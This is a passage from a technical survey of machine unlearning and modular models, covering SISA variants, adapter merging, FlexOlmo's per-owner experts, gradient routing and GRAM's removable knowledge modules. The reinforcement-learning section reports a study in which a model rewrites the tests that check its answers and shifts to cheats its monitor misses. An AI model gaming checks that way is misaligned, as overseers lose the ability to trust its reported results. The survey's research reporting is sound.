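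Chowdhury and colleagues measure capacity as the expected number of requests before every shard has lost its last working model and the developer has to start again. Take m shards of L slices, and B rotated orderings, with B no larger than L. The system fails once requests have hit the leading slice of every ordering in every shard, which makes mB different slices. When j of these are still untouched, a random request hits one of them with probability j/(mL), so the average wait is mL/j requests. Adding up the waits gives

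mL × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(mB))

SISA has one ordering, so B = 1. With five shards of four slices, the formula gives about 46 requests for SISA and 72 for S3T with four orderings. In the experiment with these settings, SISA reached its limit after about 40 requests. Using more than L orderings doesn't raise the capacity, although it can leave a better model in service until the limit is reached.

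Adding more orderings brings quickly diminishing returns. For a 1.2-gigabyte vision model with five shards of six slices each, one ordering took 0.21 gigabytes of adapters and lasted 66 requests. Six orderings took 1.26 gigabytes and lasted 124 requests, so six times the training gave less than twice the capacity. SISA would need 36 gigabytes to store its 30 full checkpoints, but if it used the same adapters, it would also need about 1.26 gigabytes.

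On the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, SISA took 2.8 times as long as S3T to handle 1,000 deletion requests, and full retraining after every request took 25 times as long. Chowdhury and colleagues report capacities up to three times SISA's, but some of their counts assume 32 or 64 slices per shard, while the models they checked for accuracy used 4 to 12. Each slice needs its own layers, and accuracy on one language task was poor with a single layer per slice.

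Training in blocks does little harm to performance by itself. Chowdhury and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a collection of instructions with answers, using four slices. The model scored 43.6% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 43.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Across eight tests, its largest loss was 3.3 points, on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

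Switching off slices also reduced accuracy only slightly on most of these tests. This small drop is not very impressive, because the untuned model already scored 41.3% on MMLU and the adapters added only about two points. Accuracy fell considerably on several text-classification tasks, where the base model was weaker and fine-tuning improved it more.

### SAFE: letting some shards share

S3T does not address the accuracy lost by training on each shard alone. *SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a shard graph, in which each node is a shard and an arrow from shard A to shard B means that A's adapter also trains on B's data. After a deletion in B, the developer has to retrain B's adapter and the adapter of every shard with an arrow to B.

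The amount of data to reprocess after a deletion depends on the shape of the graph. If each shard draws on d others at random, a deleted record affects about d adapters, each trained on about d shards, so the amount grows with d². If the shards form groups of d that share only among themselves, the affected adapters all use the same d shards, and the amount grows with d. For d = 8, that means reprocessing about 64 shards' worth of data with random sharing, but only 8 with groups. A shard that will almost certainly never receive a deletion request, such as one of synthetic data, can serve all the others with hardly any expected reprocessing.

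A closed group is equivalent to one larger shard, so any gain has to come from choosing its contents well. If a class has 64 photographs and the dataset is split at random into 64 groups, each model trains on about one photograph of the class. Dukler and colleagues would instead split the data into, for example, four parts that each contain every class, then divide each part by class into 16 groups. One adapter in each part trains on 16 photographs of the class, but it learns to distinguish them from only a sixteenth of the other classes. On a dataset of indoor scenes, this kind of grouping improved accuracy by more than 15% when deletions had to be fast.

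Dukler and colleagues used adapters that read the outputs of a frozen image model and send no gradients back through it. The developer can therefore run each picture through the base model once and reuse the stored output. This let them train hundreds of adapters in under ten minutes on one graphics processor. Deleting a picture also requires deleting its stored output. They also added a fallback that averages the base model's outputs for each class and assigns a new picture to the class with the most similar average, and removing a picture from an average takes one line of arithmetic.

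The table gives mean accuracy, in percent, over seven image datasets. One system trained on all the data reached 85.0%, and the class averages alone reached 77.0%.

| Method | 8 shards | 64 shards | 256 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISA with the same adapters | 81.4 | 68.5 | 63.3 |
| SISA with adapters and class averages | 81.4 | 69.3 | 73.8 |
| SAFE | 82.8 | 79.4 | 77.6 |

Dukler and colleagues emphasise that SAFE beats SISA by 14 points with 256 shards. But adding class averages to SISA closes more than 10 points of that gap, and the averages alone, which need no retraining, come within a point of SAFE. The graph is most useful at 64 shards, where it adds about 10 points. These figures slightly overstate SAFE's performance, because Dukler and colleagues tried several graphs at each level of sharding and reported the best.

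Sharing also helps across different kinds of data. In a test with photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art of the same 126 kinds of object, SISA kept the four styles separate and reached 67.9% accuracy. SAFE linked them and reached 76.1%, without increasing the retraining needed for a deletion.

These averages combine very different results across datasets. On Caltech-256, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, SAFE lost one percentage point of accuracy at 256 shards. On Stanford Cars, where the task is to name the model of a car, SAFE's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 36.2%, and SISA's fell to 7.0%. Dukler and colleagues suggest that sharding does less damage when the base model has already learned from similar pictures.

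### Adding adapters together

S3T and SAFE keep a separate set of adapter weights for each shard. Merging avoids this. In *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, Kuo, Setlur and colleagues fine-tune a base model M₀ on each contributor's data separately, record the change in the weights, τ, and serve the sum:

M = M₀ + τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_T

To remove contributor 2, the developer subtracts τ₂, the change that contributor's training made to the model. The developer doesn't store these individual changes, so they must first recreate τ₂ by repeating the training with the same random choices, software and hardware. They therefore still need the contributor's data to delete its influence.

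Simple addition stops working when there are many contributors. A model merged from data on 200 invented authors did no better on questions about them than the untuned base model. Kuo and colleagues fix this by choosing a random direction, up or down, for every weight before training. Each contributor's data can only move a weight in that direction or leave it unchanged, and a one-bit mask for each contributor records which weights moved. Applying an author's mask to the merged model brought the probability of the correct answers back to 99%.

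Earlier masking methods computed each mask by comparing a contributor's weights with the merged weights, so one deletion invalidated all the masks. With 500 contributors, this meant retraining on the other 499. Fixing the directions in advance reduces that number to one. The masks for 500 contributors take up about 16 times as much space as the model. The system must also identify whose mask to apply, because the merged model works poorly without one. Kuo and colleagues used models of at most 1.5 billion weights and reached 2,500 contributors by merging LoRA adapters.

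Some related designs use smaller removable parts. LMEraser, which *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) lists alongside S3T, trains a separate prompt for each portion of the private data. *TrustErase* (2026) shares one pair of LoRA matrices among many removable targets, but the developer must specify those targets before fine-tuning.

### What the base model already knows

As with SISA, none of these guarantees covers the base model. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that requests concern only fine-tuning data, and Kuo and colleagues state that exact unlearning cannot be applied to a starting model trained by another method. SAFE's experiments included Stanford Dogs, whose photographs come from ImageNet, as did the base model's pretraining data. Removing a photograph's influence from an adapter therefore probably leaves its influence on the base model intact.

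Removal also doesn't affect earlier copies of the model. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, recovered more deleted text by comparing the models before and after exact removal than by querying the earlier model alone.

The usual base model has already learned hazardous knowledge, so it fails the condition. The developer would have to train a base without the hazardous subjects and teach them through adapters reserved for trusted users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with base models of up to 5 billion weights and adapters for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When every document was labelled correctly, switching off an adapter gave nearly the same result as data filtering. In a test with half a million tokens, the model with the adapter off also resisted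 relearning about as well as a model trained on filtered data.

The result depended on the labels. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the data, the unlabelled half of the hazardous text went into the base. With the adapters off, the model then predicted text on the excluded subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. Data filtering also scored 85%, so the weakness lies in finding the documents, and adapters can't make up for it. Modules built in during pretraining reduced the figure to 60%. Even with full labels, LoRA may lack the capacity to learn a subject from much more specialist text than the small amounts used here.

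Some developers instead use an adapter to suppress what the base model knows. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), the added weights alter the signals inside selected layers while the base model stays fixed. *BLADE* lists easier rollback as a practical benefit, since disabling its adapters leaves the original model intact. For a model with public weights, this is a serious defect, because anyone who downloads it can disable the adapter and recover any hazardous knowledge it suppressed.

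Adapters are better suited to removing unwanted behaviour when the model learns it during fine-tuning. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. They trained an 8-billion-weight model on arithmetic puzzles in code, where it could cheat by rewriting the test that checked its answer. An automatic monitor detected only the crudest form of cheating. When they only penalised the cheating it caught, the model learned a different cheat and used it in about 26% of its attempts.

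Ward and colleagues then put two adapters on the frozen base model. Responses that the monitor flagged could change only the "forget" adapter, while all others changed both. With the forget adapter on, the model cheated in up to 38% of its attempts. With it off, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the model's solve rate when cheating was impossible was about 16 percentage points higher than the base model's.

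This method does not guarantee complete removal, because cheating that the monitor misses also trains the adapter that stays. In this experiment the undetected kinds never became established, perhaps because the model was already earning its reward with the detectable kind. Ward and colleagues warn that the method fails if detected and undetected cheating have too little in common, and that useful skills can end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed.

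## One expert for each data owner (FlexOlmo)

A small adapter may not hold everything a model could learn from a newspaper archive or a hospital's records. FlexOlmo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, gives each contributor a much larger removable part. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) shows how several organisations can build one model while each keeps its data on its own computers. If an organisation withdraws, the operator deletes that organisation's part, and the rest of the model keeps working without retraining.

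### Training next to a frozen anchor

In each layer of a standard language model, attention moves information between tokens, and a feedforward network then processes each token separately. In FlexOlmo, the feedforward networks are the experts. Each data owner trains one expert per layer, and all the owners share the attention weights.

Shi and colleagues first trained a public model of 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. Each owner downloads this model and copies its feedforward networks, so that every layer has two identical experts. The owner freezes the attention weights and the original expert, which serves as the anchor, and trains only the copy on the private data, for 50 billion tokens in the experiments.

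During this training, the new expert learns to work alongside the public one. All the owners use the same anchor, which makes their experts fairly compatible even though the experts never train together. In a version with four experts, the joined model averaged 46.7 points over 24 tasks. When the owners trained their copies without the anchor, the joined model averaged 38.8, only slightly above the public model's 36.9.

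The router also has to work without training on everyone's data, so FlexOlmo builds it from one vector per expert. A token reaches a layer as a list of 4,096 numbers, x, and expert i gets the score

sᵢ = rᵢ · x + bᵢ

where rᵢ is the expert's router vector and bᵢ is a negative constant (the public expert has none). The router runs the experts with the highest scores, four of them in the full model. It converts their scores into proportions and adds up their outputs in those proportions.

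The owner sets the starting value of rᵢ by running 1,000 of its documents through a separate network, which turns each document into a list of numbers reflecting its content, and averaging the lists. Training then adjusts rᵢ along with the expert, while the public expert's vector stays frozen. The developer joins the experts by stacking their vectors into one matrix, with a row for each expert.

Each owner's training teaches the router to choose between that owner's expert and the public one, but never between two owners' experts. An expert's router vector may therefore attract text that would suit another owner's expert better. The negative constant bᵢ compensates by narrowing the range of text each vector attracts, and leaving it out lowered performance by 0.9 points.

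Shi and colleagues also describe an optional step called router tuning. Each owner uses a small classifier to find public documents that resemble its private data, and the developer adjusts all the router vectors together on these documents and other public text. This used 5 billion tokens and added about one point.

### What happens when an owner opts out

To remove an owner's data, the operator deletes that owner's expert and its row in the router matrix. Suppose the router runs two experts per token and gives a certain token scores of 3 for the news expert, 2 for the public expert and 1 for the mathematics expert. The news expert supplies 73% of the output and the public expert 27%. Deleting the news expert doesn't change the other scores, because each expert's score depends only on that expert's vector and constant. The router now picks the public expert (73%) and the mathematics expert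 (27%).

Removing an owner's expert requires no retraining because no other weights depended on that owner's data. The attention weights and the public expert stayed frozen, and the other owners trained their experts separately, so the removal is exact. SISA has to retrain after a deletion because the shard's other records must stay, whereas an owner who leaves FlexOlmo withdraws the whole shard, so no records remain to retrain on.

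Router tuning weakens this guarantee because it adjusts every router vector while the departing expert is still competing with the others, partly using documents selected for similarity to the departing owner's data. A strict opt-out therefore requires either using the untuned router or repeating the tuning without that owner. Repeating it is easy, since it takes a tenth of the tokens used to train one expert, but removal then requires some retraining.

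The operator can also switch experts off for only some users. For example, a licence might allow research use of a dataset but not commercial use, and the same stored model could serve both groups.

Shi and colleagues tested an opt-out by removing the news expert. The model wrote worse news articles, and its results on unrelated tasks hardly changed. This fits the promise by Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, that owners could "opt out of the system without any major damage at inference time" (Ai2, 2025). But the full model had only a small advantage in news writing to lose. An automatic judge gave it 80.7, compared with 76.0 for the public model, which had not trained on the news dataset.

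The public model's high score shows that removing one owner's data does not remove the model's knowledge of a subject. REX is designed to remove knowledge by subject, and it does this by moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts during pretraining. As with adapters, the guarantee does not cover the base model. Shi and colleagues used an automatic classifier to remove news from the public web text, but the public model may have been trained on articles the classifier missed.

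### Earlier designs and the measured gain

Removable experts predate FlexOlmo. DEMix (2021) gave each domain of text its own feedforward networks, which a developer could add or remove after training, but text from every domain trained the shared layers. Branch-Train-Merge (2022) avoided this by training a complete copy of a starting model on each domain. It combined the copies' predictions token by token, giving more weight to copies that predicted the user's input well. A developer can remove a domain by leaving out its copy, but has to run several complete models.

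Branch-Train-MiX (2024) put the copies' feedforward networks into a single mixture-of-experts model, then trained it on all the data together, which mixed the influence of the sources again. FlexOlmo also combines the networks into one model, but without the joint training.

Shi and colleagues tested FlexOlmo by acting as the data owners themselves. They assembled seven datasets of news, creative writing, computer code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. Including the public expert, the full model has 37 billion weights and uses 20 billion of them to process each token. The table shows average scores in a small test with four datasets (public text, mathematics, educational text and code) and in the full test with all eight.

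| Model | Four datasets, 24 tasks | Eight datasets, 31 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 42.4 |
| Best owner's expert, used alone | 42.5 | 41.8 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 | 51.3 |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | 47.8 | 52.4 |
| Joint training, same compute, half the data | 46.3 | – |
| Joint training, same data, twice the compute | 51.5 | – |

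Shi and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model. The averages in the table rise by less, 30% with four datasets and 24% with eight. About half of the ten-point gain in the full test comes from mathematics and programming, where the public model scored only 8.2 and 1.1. A public model that was already good at these subjects would have gained less from the owners' data.

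The full model outperformed every individual expert on a group of five question-answering tasks. It scored 59.8, while the public model scored 58.8 and no other expert scored above 52.1 alone. Shi and colleagues attribute such gains to the router's ability to choose different experts for each token at each layer.

FlexOlmo beat Branch-Train-Merge, the best earlier merging method in these tests, by 10.1%. The lead was about 8% without router tuning, which is the fairer comparison if the opt-out has to be strict.

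A mixture-of-experts model trained on all four datasets together scored 3.7 points higher than FlexOlmo, which keeps the owners' data separate, but it needed about twice the training compute. The gap was widest in programming (27.0 for the joint model against 17.3 for FlexOlmo) and on a set of hard reasoning problems (54.4 against 47.1). With the same compute as FlexOlmo, the joint model saw only half the data and scored 1.5 points lower. These comparisons used only 100 questions per subtask, so the 1.5-point difference may be noise.

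The lead over earlier methods also depends on the data. Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026), in *MetaMoE*, tested FlexOlmo's method on an 8-billion-weight Llama model with three datasets of common-sense questions. It averaged 77.5%, while simply averaging the weights of the three fine-tuned models gave 80.5% and Branch-Train-Merge gave 79.8%. On pictures of pets, flowers and satellite views, FlexOlmo's method was far ahead of weight averaging, at 93.5% against 79.4%. Separate experts are probably worth more when the owners' data differ a lot. (Jiang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, which did better than all of these.)

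### The costs of an expert per owner

A full-size expert has 4.33 billion weights, according to Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*. The public model has about 7.3 billion, so a model with n outside owners has roughly

7.3 + 4.33n billion weights

With seven owners, the total is about 37 billion weights, or 75 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. With a hundred, it would be 440 billion, or 880 gigabytes. All the experts have to be in memory because the router may select any of them for the next token.

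Adding experts increases computation more slowly than storage, since the router runs a fixed number of them for each token. Shi and colleagues found that MMLU scores stopped improving once four experts were active. Even so, each token passes through 20 billion weights, compared with 7 billion in the public model. The researchers also added mathematics and code experts to a stronger starting model and compared it with OLMo 2, an ordinary model that Ai2 had trained from the same checkpoint with the same compute. The model with experts scored 52.8, compared with 49.8 for OLMo 2, but needed 2.5 times as much computation per token.

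Only whole experts can be removed without retraining. If a patient asks a hospital to delete one record, the hospital has to train its expert again from the public copy on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of what the public model trained on. Training the public model took 512 graphics processors three days, so at the same speed, deleting one record would take roughly 1,800 processor-hours. The hospital could divide its patients among several experts, but each would add another 4.33 billion weights. It could also use checkpoints or shards within its own training, which would reduce retraining but lower accuracy, as SISA does.

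The frozen anchor also has a drawback. Each expert works only with the public model it was trained with, so if Ai2 replaced that model with a better one, every owner would have to train a new expert. Owners who had since deleted their data or lost interest would not take part.

### What an expert gives away about its data

The owners keep their documents but share weights trained on them, and someone might use those weights to recover the text. Shi and colleagues tested this with 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each document and had it write the next 256 tokens in each of ten attempts. A document counted as extracted if at least one attempt was 90% similar to the original.

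The method recovered 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert, and 1.6% from an ordinary model trained on the mathematics data. The public model produced 0.1% of them without having been trained on them, probably because some openings have only one sensible continuation. To check the method, Shi and colleagues applied it to a model trained on a small dataset for 100 passes, and recovered 60%.

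A rate of 0.7% is about 70 documents out of 10,000, which may be acceptable to a publisher of mathematics problems but not to a hospital. Anyone with the weights can also run an expert without the others, so 1.6% may be a better guide to the risk from a published expert.

Shi and colleagues regard their figures as a likely upper bound, because they describe the mathematics dataset as the smallest and its expert trained on it three times. But their statistics list 9.9 billion tokens for the Reddit dataset and 20.3 billion for the mathematics dataset, so the Reddit expert probably repeated its data more often. For private or sensitive data, they recommend training the expert with differential privacy, and each owner could decide separately whether to do so. They did not measure how much this would reduce the expert's quality.

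The router vector could also leak information. Jiang and colleagues point out that it begins as an average over the owner's private documents, which reveals little about any single document but could reveal roughly what kind of material the owner has. Their remedy is to mix public documents into the average. However, their method gains some of its accuracy by fine-tuning all the experts together after joining them. Deleting one expert would therefore leave traces of it in the others, whereas FlexOlmo allows clean removal.

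### Published weights and reused outputs

Shi and colleagues guarantee that deleting an expert removes the associated data from the joined model, but this guarantee does not cover other models trained on the joined model's outputs. Suppose a company uses FlexOlmo to write a million practice questions while a publisher's expert is active, then trains a new model on them. If the publisher opts out a month later, the company can delete the expert, but the new model keeps whatever it learned from the questions. Removing that influence would require a record of which outputs the expert helped write and which models were trained on them.

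This kind of reuse is ordinary, and FlexOlmo's own Reddit expert is an example. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, rewrite the Reddit posts as exam questions, then trained the expert on them. If OpenAI later removed a source's data from GPT-4o mini at the source's request, neither the questions nor the expert would change.

Publishing an expert weakens the opt-out further, because Ai2 can stop offering a file for download but can't delete the copies that other people have made. *FlexMoRE*, from the University of Southern Denmark and the company Ordbogen, built new, compressed experts from the six publicly available FlexOlmo experts, including the news and Reddit ones, without Ai2's involvement. If a news publisher now withdrew from FlexOlmo, Ai2 could remove the expert from its own model, but the compressed versions would still derive from the publisher's articles.

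An owner who wants a dependable opt-out therefore needs the operator to keep the expert's weights private, and a contract that covers copies and outputs. Keeping the weights private departs from Ai2's usual practice of publishing its models in full. It also requires users to access the model through the operator's servers, and some hospitals and public bodies would not want to send their confidential data there.

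### Successors and deployment in 2026

To make the experts smaller, the Danish team (Pirchert and colleagues) subtracted the public weights from each expert's weights and kept only a low-rank approximation of the difference, which works like a LoRA adapter. They chose a separate rank for each expert. Their best mixture had 10.75 billion weights instead of 33.27 billion and averaged 47.2 on six groups of general tests, compared with 45.5 for the full-size experts. An owner can still opt out, because each compressed expert depends only on the public model and that owner's data.

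The higher score may not mean that the compressed experts kept their special knowledge. The news expert was compressed to rank 1, which cut its size by 99.96% and left it almost the same as the public expert. None of the six groups tested news writing, so the results don't measure what the news expert lost. The full-size experts may also have been interfering with general tasks, in which case shrinking them would raise the average even if they lost much of their special knowledge. The mathematics expert needed a rank of 2,048, and reasoning tasks generally benefited more from higher ranks than fact-recall tasks did.

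*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Freezing all the shared layers no longer worked. A tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the shared layers frozen, hardly better than with no training, and 46.4 when it could also change the layers that read and write tokens. Reinforcement learning required changes to the attention weights too. Morrison and colleagues let each expert change its own copy of these layers, then averaged the copies when merging the experts.

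Their model, BAR, scored 49.1 with experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything. But deleting an expert does not completely remove its influence, because its training also affected the averaged layers. A developer who had saved every expert's copy of those layers could average them again without the deleted expert's copy and retrain the router. This would take little compute, since retraining the router needs only 5% of the fine-tuning data.

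Anyone with the weights can also leave out BAR's safety expert, just as they can disable an adapter that suppresses hazardous knowledge. The model's score on safety tests rose from 74.9 to 94.0 when Morrison and colleagues added that expert. The BAR models are available for download under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use.

Use with real private data has been slower. In August 2025 Ai2 was inviting organisations with sensitive data to become its first partners. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), published in July, presents Danish Foundation Models, the national project behind *FlexMoRE*, as the main example of others building on FlexOlmo. The project hopes to use data that hospitals, universities and public bodies cannot share, but its published tests used Ai2's experts, which were trained on data Ai2 had collected itself. FlexOlmo's opt-out has so far worked in an experiment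 that did not involve a request from a real data owner.

Ai2's *EMO* (2026) describes a model with 128 small experts that are not assigned to data owners or subjects in advance. During training, all the tokens in a document must use the same limited pool of experts. Groups of experts come to specialise in subjects such as health or politics without labelled data. A user can keep only the most relevant quarter of the experts and lose about one percentage point of performance. This makes it easier to run part of a model, but data owners cannot remove their data's influence by removing experts, because any document may train any expert and every document trains the shared layers.

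## Modules that collect dangerous knowledge during pretraining

EMO's experts specialise by subject without labels, but every document still trains the layers they share. To remove virology from a model, a developer has to keep it out of those shared layers too. One way is to label some of the training text by subject before pretraining and use the labels to restrict which weights that text can update. Most of the virology knowledge then collects in a known part of the network, which the developer can delete.

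### Data filtering and its mistakes

The obvious alternative is to filter hazardous text out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, studied filtering for models with public weights, and Roland and colleagues cite it as evidence that knowledge removed this way is hard to restore. This is easy to explain, because a network can't store a document it never trained on.

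However, filtering removes a subject for every user, so a developer who wants to offer virology to a vetted laboratory but withhold it from the public has to train two models. Filters also make mistakes. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and using it removed over 8% of the training data. At those rates, a filter applied to a million documents would discard about 80,000, including some 45,000 harmless ones, and miss about 700 hazardous ones.

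### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different use for the labels. The model trains on everything, but the label on each piece of text determines which weights that text updates.

A training program runs text forward through the network, then works backwards from the error to compute the gradients. Gradient routing leaves the forward run unchanged. On the way back, it multiplies the gradients at chosen points by a mask, usually 1 or 0, that depends on the label. In code, this takes one extra line per layer:

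output = mask × activation + (1 − mask) × stopgrad(activation)

The stopgrad function returns its input unchanged but blocks the gradient. The prediction is therefore the same for any mask, but where the mask is 0, the text cannot change the weights that produced that activation.

To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues add spare neurons to some layers, route the labelled text to them during training, and delete them afterwards. A little fine-tuning on harmless text then repairs the damage from the deletion. They tested this on a model with 28 million weights, trained to write children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the data.

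When every forest story was labelled, data filtering resisted relearning best. After Cloud and colleagues corrected for the general harm gradient routing did to the model, it matched RMU, a post-hoc method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. When some forest stories were unlabelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after a relearning test with 64 forest stories. But gradient routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the harm grew as more text was routed.

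They also tried a model with 700 million weights, using just 20 words and word pieces as labels, including "virus", "DNA" and "COVID". Deleting the target neurons damaged the whole model, raising its loss by 1.94 on ordinary web text and by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers. After 32 steps of repair on web text and a relearning test with two hazardous examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology papers but only 0.03 above it on web text. This is a modest difference after a very light attack. The gap hardly changed (0.17) when they left the 20 words out of the measurement, so the deleted neurons had held information about more than those words.

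### Absorption

Routing a few examples of a subject to one part of a network seems to make the rest of the subject collect there too. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one position in the network's internal signal. After training, the words most closely aligned with that position included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed.

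The proposed explanation is that the labelled text builds features in the chosen region that are useful for the whole subject. Those features then help predict related text that has no label, which leaves little error for the rest of the network to learn from.

A toy model shows how much this can achieve. Its prediction on virology text is the sum of two numbers, *c* from the shared weights and *m* from a virology module. Both start at 0, and the correct prediction is 10. A labelled document moves only *m*, by half of the remaining error, while an unlabelled document moves *c* and *m* each by a quarter of it.

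| Document | *c* (shared) | *m* (module) | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, labelled | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2, unlabelled | 1.25 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 3, labelled | 1.25 | 7.5 | 1.25 |
| 4, unlabelled | 1.56 | 7.81 | 0.63 |
| After many more | 1.67 | 8.33 | 0 |

Deleting the module leaves 1.67, a sixth of what the model learned, even though half of the documents had no label. A filter would have dropped the labelled half and trained *c* alone on the other half until it reached 10. If an unlabelled document comes first in this toy example, the shared weights end up with a third instead of a sixth.

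Absorption can only happen if the module is running when the model trains on the unlabelled text. This would explain why Cloud and colleagues found no such effect with DEMix, where just one expert per layer processes each text. Unlabelled forest stories went to the expert for ordinary stories, so that expert learned about forests instead.

### Masking the weights' own gradients

Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations, the signals that pass between layers. Gradients reach the early layers through the later ones, so blocking them at one point also changes the updates of weights that are supposed to learn. The method also doesn't protect the weights that write each layer's result back into the network. Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues published in December 2025, computes all the gradients normally, then sets those of the protected weights to zero just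 before the update.

The method sorts training text into three groups. Text labeled hazardous updates only the removable weights. When text is confidently judged harmless, the method switches off the removable weights so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network in the usual way. In the largest model, the removable part was only one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feedforward neurons in each layer.

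To measure absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish, then deleted the weights reserved for Spanish. They had left 144 million tokens of the Spanish text, a fifth of the total, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. In effect, only 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the remaining weights. With filtering, the figure would be 100% by definition. The leak shrank as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but all of these models are very small.

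Shilov and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. With all masks off, Spanish text produced much larger relative updates than English text in the weights reserved for Spanish, which fits the absorption account. The evidence from the other weights is weaker, because both languages produced updates of similar size there. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates also matters.

Removing biology from a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia was a harder test than separating Spanish from English, because an article on medicine or chemistry may contain plenty of biology. The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less computing an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. The penalty should be high on biology and low on everything else.

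| Test articles | Filter for biology only | Filter for biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The negative numbers arise because the filtered models were trained on more articles about other subjects, using the computing that filtering saved. All three methods removed nearly all of the biology by this measure, so filtering would have been adequate here. The narrow filter also did far less harm to the related subjects. Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models may learn more from the few documents a filter misses.

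In the relearning test, the model with its biology weights deleted took 350 steps to recover the subject, as many as the broadly filtered model. Part of its resistance to relearning came from being slightly worse overall. It took about as long to relearn biology as a narrowly filtered model of equal general ability, but its loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the removal was shallow.

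Selective gradient masking had a more serious weakness as a way to give some users access. Even before deletion, when the model was supposed to know biology, it had an 85% compute penalty on the subject. The removable weights were too few and too isolated to learn it well. Loosening the masks and adding neurons cut this penalty to 30%, but deletion then raised it to only 88% instead of 99%.

### How GRAM trains its modules

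GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) aims to produce a model that knows a subject with its module on and resembles a filtered model with the module off. It can handle several subjects at once. Researchers at the company AE Studio developed GRAM with Anthropic and published it in July 2026.

Roland and colleagues add a group of extra neurons to the feedforward network of every layer for each dangerous subject. Together, a subject's neurons form its module. The original feedforward networks, the attention weights and everything else make up the core. With four subjects, each layer computes

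output = core(x) + m₁·module₁(x) + m₂·module₂(x) + m₃·module₃(x) + m₄·module₄(x)

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. GRAM has no learned router. During training, the label of the text sets the switches, and afterwards the developer sets them for each group of users.

Two probabilities control the training. Auxiliary spread is the chance that a batch of labelled text updates the core as well as its own module, and core robustness is the chance that a random module runs during a batch of general text.

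| Training text | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core, sometimes with one random module (core robustness) | Everything that runs |
| Labelled, such as virology | The core and the virology module | The module always, the core sometimes (auxiliary spread) |
| Unlabelled, in one experiment | The core and all modules | Everything |

In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues set auxiliary spread to 0.5 and core robustness to 0.2. Out of 100 virology batches, all trained the virology module and about 50 also trained the core. Out of 1,000 general batches, about 800 ran the core alone, and each of the four modules ran with the core in about 50.

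The core does learn from virology text, so Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies when it describes the general weights as frozen while the module learns. Deleting the module is therefore not exact unlearning, and it would not satisfy a request to erase a particular paper. Exact unlearning would require both auxiliary spread and the probability of running a module on general text to be zero. If only auxiliary spread were zero, the core's updates on general text would still depend on whichever module was running.

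### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues wanted to know how much of a subject disappears with its module. Raw loss is hard to interpret, because it falls quickly at the start of training and very slowly later, so a small gap near the end can represent an enormous amount of training. They convert loss into training time instead. An ordinary model of the same size trains on all the data, and they record its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way. The compute ratio of another model is

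(steps the ordinary model needed to reach the other model's loss) ÷ (steps in the ordinary model's whole run)

To estimate the number of steps, s, for losses that fall between measurements, they fit a curve of the form A·(s + s₀)^(−α). Suppose the ordinary model's loss on virology follows 8·s^(−0.1), so it is 3.41 after 5,000 steps and 3.18 after 10,000, when training ends. If a GRAM model with the virology module off has a loss of 3.41, its compute ratio is 0.5, although its loss is only 7% higher than the ordinary model's final loss. A model that does better than the ordinary one gets a ratio above 1, so a loss of 3.10 gives about 1.3.

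A good result is a ratio near 1 on everything the model should know and a low ratio on the rest. Even perfect filtering leaves a ratio well above zero, because early training teaches grammar, common words and how scientific papers are laid out, and a model can learn all of that from harmless text. A ratio of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half of the facts are gone, and the useful comparison is between GRAM and a filtered model.

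### What disappears with a module

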